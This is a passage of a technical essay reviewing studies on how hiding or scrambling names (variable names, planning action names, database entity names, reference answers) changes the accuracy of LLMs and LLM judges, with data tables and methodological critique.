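There were only 37 classes and 96 contest problems, so differences of two or three points mean little. But the look-alike strings were the worst choice in both sets by a clear margin, because they make it difficult for a model to keep track of which variable is which. Labels like TOOL_A and TOOL_B are easier to keep track of than long random codes.

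Part of the drop may come from memorization. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the old output, which was now wrong. On contest problems, Llama 4 Maverick did so nine times with the original names, five times with look-alike strings and three times with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped it reproduce answers from its training data.

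Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer models on short Python functions. They replaced the variable names with common ones from unrelated projects.

| Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% |

Renaming the variables hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 20 points or more after any change to the published benchmark, even when the original names were kept, so it is doubtful that the model depended heavily on them. Its accuracy fell to 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues changed only the inputs, and to 76.2% when they kept the inputs but told it to pay attention to types and errors. GPT-5.2 had most likely memorised many of the published answers, and its real accuracy was probably below 80% with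 or without the names.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested seven small models on 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked through in an earlier study. Misleading names hurt the best model much more than uninformative ones did. That model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading names. The students' scores varied less, at 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0% respectively. By contrast with the small model, the larger models that Le, Pham and colleagues tested coped fairly well with misleading names in contest code.

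Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on hardware designs. After neutral renaming, one model's average accuracy fell by 1.0 point and the other's rose by 9.8 points. Yet 10.2% of the first model's correct answers and 19.5% of the second's became wrong. Neutral names probably removed misleading hints in some designs and useful ones in others. Hiding identifiers from an LLM judge could likewise correct some of its verdicts and make others wrong.

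The code alone is enough to work out a program's output, but often not its purpose. Le, Pham and colleagues asked models to summarise Python classes, including one that implemented the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game. Without them, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid, and never said what the code was for. Removing the names lowered its average score for summaries of whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On contest problems, where the original names already gave little information, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, so these scores themselves depend on an LLM judge.

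### When a variable name is evidence

A judge scoring readability needs to see the original names. Code full of names like `zhVMfD` deserves a lower score than code with names like `total_sum`, and masking the names would hide the difference. Local variable names are irrelevant to whether the program gives the right output, but judges don't always separate the two criteria. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges sometimes rejected correct code for reasons unrelated to its function. Using a separate judge for each criterion, as for plans, would make that mistake less likely.

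Correctness also depends on what the program is supposed to do, and sometimes only a name indicates this. Suppose a function called `average` adds up a list of numbers but doesn't divide by how many there are. The name makes the error clear, but if the function is renamed `f1`, it looks like a correct function for adding numbers. The judges that Moon and colleagues tested had a task description, so they could do without the names. In code review, there may be no such description. The remedy, as for arguments with unstated premises, is for someone to write down what the function should do before the program hides its name.

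Some names affect how a program runs. Tests may call a function by name, and Python code can pass a value to a parameter by name, so renaming either one in only some places would break the program. In Java, giving a method a name already used in a parent class can accidentally override the parent's method. Fourteen of the 226 faults that Gheyi and colleagues collected came from tools renaming a method. After renaming anything, a masking program should compile the code and, if possible, run it to confirm that its output is unchanged. Otherwise the judge may correctly reject a program that the renaming broke.

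A placeholder can preserve some of what a name conveys. If a program writes a password to its log, a judge of security needs to know that the value is a password, and `secret_1` would convey this better than `var3`. Renaming `timeout_ms` to `timeout_1` would hide the mistake of assigning it a value in seconds, but `var1_ms` would leave the mistake visible because it keeps the unit.

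## Planning problems with every action name scrambled

Masking can make a judge less accurate by removing facts it needs, or by making the text harder to follow even when every fact remains. In tool plans and code, masking usually does both, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributes. Classical planning problems avoid this difficulty because they state every rule. Without the original names, a model still has everything it needs to solve the problem, so any drop in its success comes from the text being harder to follow.

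### Blocksworld and its scrambled version

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a given arrangement. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For example, the hand can stack block a on block b only if it is holding a and nothing is on top of b.

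Researchers scramble the problem by renaming the actions and facts without changing the rules. The new names in this small example come from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024).

| | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a and b are on the table and clear; the hand is empty | planet a, planet b, province a, province b, harmony |
| Goal | a is on top of b | a craves b |
| Step 1 | pick up a | attack a |
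| Step 2 | stack a on b | overcome a, b |
| Step 2 requires | holding a; b is clear | pain a; province b |

A plan that skips step 1 fails in both columns. With ordinary names, the hand cannot stack a block it isn't holding. With scrambled names, "overcome" requires "pain a", which only "attack a" would have made true. Someone who had never heard of Blocksworld could find the fault in the scrambled version by following the rules.

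A program called VAL checks plans automatically. It goes through a plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating the facts, and then checks whether the goal has been reached. Its verdict doesn't depend on the names, so it has the renaming invariance that a judge of structure should have. Researchers can also use it to measure exactly how much a model's success rate falls when the names are scrambled.

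Drew McDermott created a disguised planning problem called Mystery, and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) later disguised Blocksworld in a similar way. Some versions use misleading English words, as in the table, and others use random strings.

### Early results

Language models from 2022 to 2024 rarely solved scrambled problems. A second 2023 paper with the same main title reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, one with misleading words and none with random names. A later version of the benchmark paper *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 solved 26 with misleading words and 12 with random names. It attributes GPT-4's success on the ordinary version mostly to pattern matching, on the grounds that a model that reasoned from the rules should cope with any names.

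*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* tested scrambled problems on a model trained specifically to write plans, but only for unscrambled ones. None of the model's plans were valid. It tended to write actions from the original problem, such as "put down object 1", instead of using the new names. Those actions often formed a workable plan for ordinary Blocksworld. A judge could make a similar mistake by grading the familiar plan instead of the one it was given.

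### Newer models lose much less

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested later models on much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks of eight types, including running a lift, making sandwiches for children with allergies and arranging up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. For the scrambled version, they replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string. Each model had one attempt at each task, without tools, and VAL checked the plans.

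| Model or program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won part of a 2023 international competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu when the names were ordinary, and almost as many when they were scrambled. The early failures therefore don't reflect a permanent limit of language models, and scrambling names may hurt models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro even less.

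Each model tried each task only once, so differences of a few tasks mean little. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, solved 39 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks with scrambled names and 35 with ordinary ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on scrambled tasks to get these results, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. An LLM judge often has much less room to reason. If it must give an immediate score or a one-sentence justification, it can't make up for missing names by thinking for longer, so masking might hurt its performance more than these figures suggest.

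Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning also showed leakage. The model regularly recognised four of the eight task types from their structure, even though every name was a random string. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the grid and the rules for pushing. But recognition doesn't explain its success. After scrambling, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four types it recognised and seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

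A developer who wants to hide what a set of tools is for should expect strong models to work it out from how the tools fit together.

### Replacing the names gradually

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated how hard a problem's structure is from how hard its names make it. They measured structural difficulty by the number of steps in the shortest plan, which renaming can't change. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time with more of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless tokens.

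| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model solved 27 of the 40 problems with all the original names and 16 with none. With so few problems, the small rise at the end is probably noise. The overall fall from 27 to 16 is more convincing, although the 95% intervals for the two figures overlap slightly.

Qwen never refused to answer. Its extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions weren't met. Debnath and colleagues also counted any plan that used a name missing from the renamed problem as a failure, so some of these failures may have come from using the wrong names rather than from bad planning. A judge has to read the names but not write them, so it would avoid some of those mistakes.

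Debnath and colleagues also tried to predict the length of the shortest plan without solving the problem. A classical formula that uses only the rules, the starting facts and the goal had a rank correlation with the true length of 0.89 on ordinary Blocksworld and 0.92 on a scrambled version. A developer could use a formula like this to check whether a mask does more damage on plans with a harder structure.

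Another result seems to contradict the main one, but it compares different problems. The same model solved 30% of a set with ordinary names and 35% of a separately generated set with scrambled names. A difference in difficulty between the sets could have hidden the drop in performance from scrambling. Comparing a judge's scores on this month's masked plans with its scores on last month's unmasked plans could mislead in the same way.

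### Some replacement names are worse than others

*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) compared different sets of replacement names on Blocksworld and two easy grid tasks, unlocking a door and going to an object. The rules were the same under every set of names, and a symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. The table shows how often two models succeeded when they wrote a plan in one go.

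| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Hardest names tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |

Using random words as action names barely affected the task of going to an object, but other names cut DeepSeek-R1's success on it to less than a third. A result for one set of scrambled names is therefore weak evidence about another set. Similarly, Moon and colleagues found that the length of random variable names changed a code judge's verdicts. Obadinma and Zhu did not test a full set of plain numbered labels such as TOOL_1.

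The names also affected how long DeepSeek-R1 reasoned. With random words, its output on Blocksworld was about 80% longer on average than with the original names. But on the task of going to an object, the hardest names made its output about 23% shorter, and it used words that signal self-correction, such as "wait", less than a third as often. A developer can't rely on a judge to check more carefully when the names are confusing, because it may check less.

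Obadinma and Zhu told DeepSeek-R1 to translate the symbols into ordinary names, using the rules as a guide. On the task of going to an object, it recovered most of the meanings, including those in the sets of names that had made it fail. It then planned well using its own translations.

A judge that sees masked names might therefore do better if it first wrote down what each placeholder does. Nobody seems to have tested this. Writing the descriptions would be harmless if the mask is meant to hide a brand, but it would undo a mask meant to hide what the tools are for.

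### Solving a problem is different from grading a plan

All the results so far are about models that write plans. A judge has an easier job in one respect, because it only has to follow a finished plan, not search for one. But a good planner isn't necessarily a good judge. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied models trained on valid plans with ordinary names. The models' internal states could distinguish valid actions from invalid ones even when the probabilities they gave those actions did not.

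In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of Blocksworld plans, both with ordinary names and with misleading words in their place. For each of 100 problems, GPT-4 judged five plans: a correct one, one with an impossible action, one that missed the goal, a random one and one it had written itself. The researchers used VAL, a plan validator, to determine the right answers.

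| | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans accepted | 131 of 155 | 3 of 103 |
| Faulty plans rejected | 281 of 345 | 395 of 397 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy of a judge that rejects everything | 69.0% | 79.4% |

Stechly and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy with ordinary names, but their error counts imply the 82.4% shown here. If the published figure were used, scrambling the names would appear to have improved the judge's accuracy.

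Scrambling the names made the judge useless. GPT-4 rejected almost every plan and got only one more verdict right than it would have by rejecting them all. The problem showed only in its verdicts on valid plans. Overall accuracy hardly changed because most of the plans were faulty, and the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real faults it detects, rose from 81% to more than 99%.

GPT-4's reasons were also poor. It rejected all 100 of the scrambled plans that Stechly and colleagues had given an impossible action, but correctly explained the fault in only 24. With ordinary names, it rejected 70 of these plans and correctly explained the fault in eight.

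Scrambled names made GPT-4 harsher, but random variable names usually made code judges more lenient. The direction of the shift seems hard to predict, so a developer can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

A more careful procedure may help. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, check it and try again if it found a fault, for up to ten rounds. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held and write down the resulting state. The table shows how often its final plan was correct when it decided each check by a majority of five votes.

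| | No checking | Model checks its own plans | Program checks the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ordinary names | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

With misleading names, the model's own checks worked about as well as the program's. A judge that rejected nearly everything, as GPT-4 did, probably would not have done as well. But the success rate depends on planning as well as judging, and it reached only 37.3% even with perfect checks. Bohnet and colleagues don't report how many valid scrambled plans the model rejected.

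The instruction to check every action mattered, at least with ordinary names. On a set of larger Blocksworld problems, checking raised the success rate from 55.7% to 79.5% when the prompt included the detailed instructions and the rules of the problem. Without the instruction to verify each action, the rate rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. A masked judge probably needs such instructions at least as much, because it can't infer what a step does from its name.

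The two studies used different models, prompts and problem descriptions, so it isn't clear why Gemini did so much better than GPT-4. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither study shows how a current frontier model would grade scrambled plans. For formal problems like Blocksworld, a program such as VAL is the better judge. The results matter more for plans in ordinary language, which no program can check completely.

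### A judge that met placeholders after its validation

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, used an LLM judge on text with real values and then on text with placeholders. They asked models to write programs that solve problems such as finding a meeting time. The programs were supposed to search for the answer, but the models often worked it out first in their written reasoning, which the researchers call solver-like behaviour. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning and flagged each paragraph that showed this behaviour.

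To discourage solver-like reasoning, Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in scheduling problems with labels such as Person1, Day1 and T1. The program received the real values only when it ran. According to the judge, the amount of solver-like reasoning fell by 97%. The programs were no less accurate, perhaps because the labels still showed what kind of thing each value was. One model's overall reasoning became 54% longer and the other's 31% shorter.

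Amonkar and colleagues developed the judge on reasoning that contained real values, where it agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 paragraphs. They then checked some of its verdicts on the placeholder text.

| Human check of the judge | Real values | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged paragraphs that the human also flagged | 38 of 42 | 4 of 10 |
| Unflagged paragraphs that the human also left unflagged | 65 of 68 | 20 of 20 |

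In the six disputed paragraphs, the model was interpreting a constraint or considering how its program should handle values it couldn't see. The judge had misclassified this as solving the problem. Ten paragraphs is a small sample, but the drop from 38 of 42 is too large for chance alone to explain.

The judge had not necessarily become worse at reading, because the share of its flags that are right also falls when real cases become rarer. Suppose a judge catches every real case and wrongly flags 1% of harmless paragraphs. If 250 of 1,000 paragraphs are real cases, it flags those 250 and about eight others, so 97% of its flags are right. If only five are real cases, it flags those five and about ten others, so only a third are right.

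Here, too, the judge's false alarms probably became less common but made up a larger share of what it flagged once placeholders replaced the real values. It flagged about 25% of the text with real values and 0.5% of the text with placeholders. Combined with the human checks, these figures suggest that it wrongly flagged roughly 2% of the text before the change and 0.3% after.

The judge's agreement with people therefore has to be measured again after masking, because nobody has tested the judge on masked text and masking may change how often the property occurs. A single overall agreement figure isn't enough. A judge that flags 0.5% of the text and is wrong about most of what it flags can still agree with people more than 99% of the time.

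The check on unflagged paragraphs also has limits. Amonkar and colleagues conclude that the judge overcounted, so the true reduction was at least as large as the one they measured. That conclusion depends on the judge missing very few real cases. They sensibly checked unflagged paragraphs that mentioned placeholders alongside words such as "first" or "earliest", and found no missed cases among 20. But that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14% in paragraphs of that kind.

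A judge validated on plans with real tool names would need to be validated again on masked plans, with new human labels for both the plans it accepts and the ones it rejects. The labelers should see the original plans. If they read only the masked versions, they could miss the same faults as the judge, which would inflate their agreement with it.

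## Matching database records with the entity names removed

Names are a large part of the evidence in some tasks, unlike in a scrambled planning problem, where the model doesn't need the original names. One such task is *entity alignment*, in which a program merging two databases has to decide which records describe the same film, person or disease. Comparing names is an obvious first step. Experiments on entity alignment show how far a judge's scores fall without names, and how hard it is to tell whether the fall is a good or bad sign.

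### A film and its franchise

Entity alignment usually concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links, such as the link between a film and its director. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) gives an example from DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia, and Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Each has a record named "The Fast and the Furious" that lists the same director, but DBpedia's record describes the 2001 film and Wikidata's describes the whole series. The right decision is NON-MATCH, which a matching system makes in the example.

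An LLM judge then gave that decision a 3 on a scale of 0 to 10, apparently because the shared name and director outweighed the difference between a film and a series. Without the names, the judge would still see the shared director but have one less reason to merge the records.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal tested three judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7. They used three pairs of databases:

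- DBpedia and Wikidata.
- DBpedia and YAGO, another collection of general knowledge.
- MeSH, which the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical articles, and SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records.

They took 500 pairs of records that really match from each pair of databases and changed them in seven ways, one at a time. The changes included anonymising the names, removing 30% or 50% of the other evidence, and shuffling the order of the information, which should make no difference.

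### Measuring the change in scores

Ravideshik and Kejriwal compare the scores before and after a change with three measures. The first is the average drop,

s̄(before) − s̄(after),

where s̄ is the mean score. The next is Spearman's rank correlation, which shows whether the pairs stay in the same order. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the change in the rank of pair i and n is the number of pairs. The last measure is the share of pairs that lose more than two points,

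100% × (number of pairs with sᵢ(before) − sᵢ(after) > 2) / n.

Take four pairs with these invented scores:

| Pair | With names | Without names | Drop | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The mean falls from 8.5 to 6.75, so the average drop is 1.75. Every rank changes by one, so Σ dᵢ² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Only pair C's score falls by more than two points, so the share of large drops is 25%. If every pair's score had fallen by 1.75 points, the average drop would be the same, but the correlation would be 1 and there would be no large drops.

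The correlation after anonymisation has to be compared with the correlation after a harmless change, such as shuffling. Judges give most true matches a high score, so even small changes in score can reorder them. With a short prompt on DBpedia and YAGO, GPT-4o-mini's correlation was only 0.52 after anonymisation, but it was also 0.52 after shuffling.

### Large drops on biomedical records

Each judge used three prompts. The detailed prompt asked it to reason about the system's decision in eight steps, and the short prompt asked it only to score the decision. The prediction prompt left out the decision and asked how likely the two records were to describe the same thing. The table shows the share of biomedical pairs whose score fell by more than two points when the names were removed.

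| Judge | Detailed prompt | Short prompt | Prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8% | 48.0% | 60.6% |

In six of the nine conditions, between 61% and 69% of pairs had large drops. Shuffling the information caused large drops in at most 8% of pairs in any condition on any database. With the short prompt, the rank correlation on biomedical records was 0.72 to 0.86 after shuffling, but −0.08 to 0.16 after anonymisation. A pair's score with names therefore barely predicted its score without them.

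Scores on general-knowledge records were stable. In 16 of the 18 conditions, no more than 6.2% of pairs had large drops. The two exceptions, 11.8% and 15.6%, came from GPT-4o-mini with the detailed prompt.

### Why the biomedical scores fell

Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute the collapse to the rarity of exact MeSH and SNOMED CT terms in the judges' training text. Without the names, they argue, a judge has nothing familiar to use. They also take a collapse as a sign that the judge had been relying on memorised names instead of the evidence.

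If memorised names drove the scores, hiding them should lower scores most where the names are best known. Yet films and cities lost few points, while obscure medical terms lost many. Memorisation could still explain this if the remaining fields leak the name, since a judge may recognise a famous film from its director and year. In that case, obscure films should lose more points than famous ones, but the published results do not separate famous films from obscure ones.

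A simpler explanation is that the names held most of the useful evidence in the biomedical records. MeSH arranges its terms in a tree, while SNOMED CT defines its terms by logical relations. The two share no attributes or relations, so removing the names leaves little to compare between their records.

The other changes support this interpretation. Removing half of the other evidence lowered the average biomedical score by at most 0.64 points, whereas anonymisation lowered it by 1.07 to 4.36 points. On the general-knowledge records, neither change lowered the average score by more than 0.7 points, presumably because either the names or the other facts were enough on their own. Removing both at once would test this explanation.

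The detailed prompt and the prediction prompt both forbid the judge to use stored knowledge and tell it to treat every entity as previously unknown. Both also ask the judge whether replacing the names with anonymous IDs would change the result. A judge that followed these instructions perfectly should have lost few points when the names were actually removed.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had fewer large drops with the detailed prompt than with the short one, but Claude Opus 4.7 had more. No judge had fewer large drops with the prediction prompt than with the short one. So either the judges could not suppress what they knew, or stored knowledge was not the main cause of the drops.

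The instructions also wrongly treat any use of a name as a use of memory. A judge can tell that "Asthma" and "Asthma (disorder)" are nearly the same by comparing the two pieces of text, without any knowledge of asthma.

A judge should be unsure when it reads two anonymous records with almost nothing in common. If its score falls from 9 to 5, which the prediction prompt defines as ambiguous, it may be responding correctly to the loss of evidence, even though every fall in score looks like a failure because all 500 pairs were true matches.

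### A shortcut or part of the evidence

Researchers disagreed about whether to rely on names in entity alignment well before anyone used LLM judges for it. *A Benchmarking Study of Matching Algorithms for Knowledge Graph Entity Alignment* (2023) found that comparing names alone worked better than two methods based on the links between entities, and recommends using names whenever they are available. *Entity Alignment For Knowledge Graphs* (2022) warns that methods that depend on names fail where the names mean nothing. Its example is a company trying to find one person's debit cards, whose numbers don't resemble each other.

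According to *LightEA* (2022), the second version of OpenEA, a standard benchmark, encodes the web addresses of DBpedia and YAGO entities because the original addresses gave away the names.

How much names help in matching records depends on which non-matches are in the test. In *HELEA*, Jang, Kim and Ko (2026) found that 81.71% of the true matches between DBpedia and Wikidata in the standard data have identical names, as do 99.92% of those between DBpedia and YAGO. Random non-matches rarely share a name, so a program that only compares names does very well. Jang and colleagues built harder tests by adding 15,000 non-matches for each pair of databases, nearly all with identical names, such as a play and a film both called *Romeo and Juliet*.

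The table compares the paper's own system, HELEA, with a program that checks only whether the names are identical. It shows how often each method ranked the right match first on the standard tests, and how accurate its yes-or-no decisions were on the harder tests.

| Test | Names only | HELEA |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia–Wikidata, standard | 82.5% | 99.3% |
| DBpedia–Wikidata, same-name non-matches | 41.1% | 96.8% |
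| DBpedia–YAGO, standard | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| DBpedia–YAGO, same-name non-matches | 45.7% | 93.7% |

HELEA first shortlists candidates with a small model trained for the task. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, then compares the candidates' names and surrounding facts, and the system combines the two models' scores. Both models saw the names, but the system still rejected most candidates that had the same name and were not matches. So a system can avoid being misled by the names it sees if the records contain enough other facts.

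These tests also suggest that a developer can detect reliance on names without hiding them, by adding cases where trusting the names gives the wrong answer, like the film and its franchise. Masking would do little for a judge that handles those cases well, but it might help one that fails them, provided that the rest of the record is informative.

As with tool names, the dispute is partly about the judging criterion. Entity names are legitimate evidence of whether two records describe the same thing, but they are only a surface cue if the judge has to decide whether the relations alone support a match.

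Matching also makes it harder to choose placeholders, because the names come from two databases and whether they agree is part of the evidence. There are two obvious options:

- **Identical names share a placeholder.** Both records for "The Fast and the Furious" would be named NAME_1. The judge could see that the names agree but could not use the title to recall anything about the films.
- **Every record gets its own placeholder.** The records would be NAME_1 and NAME_2, which hides the agreement as well, and might even suggest that the names differ.

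Comparing the two masks could help explain the sharp drop in biomedical scores. If scores stayed high when identical names shared a placeholder, the judges had been comparing the names. If scores still fell, the judges had probably been using associations with the names, or small differences in wording that the mask removed.

Synonyms are harder still. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should share a placeholder only if they mean the same thing, so the masking program would first have to determine whether they do, which is the judge's task.

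### Hiding the system's decision

Ravideshik and Kejriwal also studied the effect of hiding the matching system's decision. They suspected that showing a judge MATCH or NON-MATCH biases it toward justifying that decision, which they call *anchor bias*.

They tested two matching systems, EasyEA and NeuSymEA, and a simplified version of each. For each system they sampled 250 pairs it had matched and 250 random pairs it had not. With the detailed and short prompts, the judge saw the decision and scored how well justified it was. With the prediction prompt, the judge scored how likely the records were to match.

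They summarise the scores as AUROC, the measure that Ma and colleagues used, in which guessing gives 0.5. With the decision visible, AUROC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. With the decision hidden, it was 0.98 to 1.00 for NeuSymEA and 0.93 to 0.95 on the biomedical records. The two sets of figures measure different things, so the higher figures don't by themselves show an improvement.

Suppose a system makes four correct decisions, and the judge has the right opinion of all four pairs:

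| Pair | Decision | Score for the decision | Score for a match, decision hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MATCH | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | MATCH | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | NON-MATCH | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | NON-MATCH | 10 | 0 |

When the decision is hidden, AUROC is the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, which is 1 here. Applying the same calculation to the scores for the decisions gives 0, even though the judge endorsed every correct decision. For those scores, AUROC should compare correct decisions with incorrect ones.

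Ravideshik and Kejriwal define it that way, but their published figures suggest that they calculated it the other way. For example, GPT-4o's scores for NeuSymEA on DBpedia and YAGO had an AUROC of 0.12 with the short prompt. GPT-4o gave at least 5 out of 10 to about 499 of the 500 decisions, and under their definition the published precision would mean that only half of those decisions were correct. But NeuSymEA finds the right partner for about 97% of records on this data, and random pairs almost never match, so nearly all 500 decisions must have been correct. The published precision fits the share of MATCH decisions instead, which was exactly half.

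The low figure therefore seems to show only that NON-MATCH decisions scored an average of 1.1 points higher than MATCH decisions, which is reasonable because two random records are usually obviously different. The figure also doesn't show that GPT-4o is a good judge, since a judge that approved every decision would have done about as well on this sample.

The figure of 0.87, from Claude Opus 4.7's scores for EasyEA on DBpedia and YAGO, probably has a different flaw. Many of the pairs labeled NON-MATCH in EasyEA's sample were probably real matches. The figure fell to 0.51 when the decision was hidden. Judging by the published figures, Claude rejected about 70% of the NON-MATCH decisions when it saw them, and rated a similar share of such pairs as likely matches when it did not. Random pairs should not look like matches so often. Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute this to the near-identical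 names in these databases, but the judges had no trouble with NeuSymEA's sample from the same databases.

Another experiment reversed the decision but kept the records the same. The score moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs. With the short prompt, Claude's scores for NeuSymEA on DBpedia and Wikidata moved by an average of 9.64 points out of 10. This, too, is weak evidence of anchoring, because a judge that always favored the decision it was shown would give high scores both times. A good judge should change its score when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one. Ravideshik and Kejriwal accept this, and do not present the result as proof of bias.

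Their comparison with human scores is fairer. The two of them independently scored 102 pairs, including some difficult non-matches with similar names. Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with theirs when the decision was visible and 0.96 when it was hidden. On this evidence, hiding the decision helps a little at most.

It would not have solved the problem with the film and its franchise. When the model saw the two records without a decision, it predicted a match with a score of 8 out of 10. The shared name and director were enough to mislead it.

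Ma and colleagues' test of a helper model is better evidence for hiding a proposed answer, because the model endorsed more wrong values when it could see them. A developer can evaluate a matching decision without showing it to the judge by having the judge make its own prediction and a program compare the two. If the judge gives a match a score of s out of 10, the program gives a MATCH decision s and a NON-MATCH decision 10 − s. For the film and its franchise, the correct decision, NON-MATCH, would get 10 − 8 = 2, close to the 3 it got from the judge that saw it.

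This conversion would also provide the control that the study lacks, because it puts both kinds of score on one scale. But it works only for scoring the decision itself. To assess whether the system gave good reasons, the judge has to read them, and they will usually reveal the decision.

### When the judge believes a different answer

Judges that mark answers to factual questions give a stronger reason to hide recognisable names. Such a judge is given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate agrees with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how judges mark when the reference contradicts the answer the judge would have given.

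One study took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. For example, for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the study changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an unrelated name from elsewhere in the data. A candidate answer of Bing Russell matches the new reference, so the judge should mark it correct. GPT-4o marked it incorrect on the grounds that the reference was wrong.

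Lee and colleagues paired each reference with both candidates, so the right verdict was "correct" for half the pairs and "incorrect" for the other half. The table shows the accuracy of four of their 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
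| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o's errors were mostly rejections of candidates that agreed with the false reference. It accepted only 14% of these, but it rejected 85.5% of the candidates that disagreed. Larger models were not consistently better, though GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points.

Two further results suggest that the judges' stored knowledge caused the loss of accuracy. A judge lost almost no accuracy when the replacement was one of its own answers, so the judges could follow an unusual reference. Every judge also lost more accuracy when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Lee and colleagues chose both groups by Wikipedia page views, and the famous group included Elizabeth II.

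If a program replaced the name with PERSON_1 in both the reference and the candidate, the judge could not use its stored knowledge about Elizabeth II. It could still recall the answer to the question, but it could not detect that PERSON_1 was someone else. Nobody seems to have tried this, but researchers have tested masks for company names, which can also call up stored knowledge.

Masking names would have the same difficulty with synonyms as in entity alignment. A program has to know that "Natasha Obama" and "Sasha Obama" are the same person before it can give them one placeholder. If the names are identical, a short answer may not need an LLM judge.

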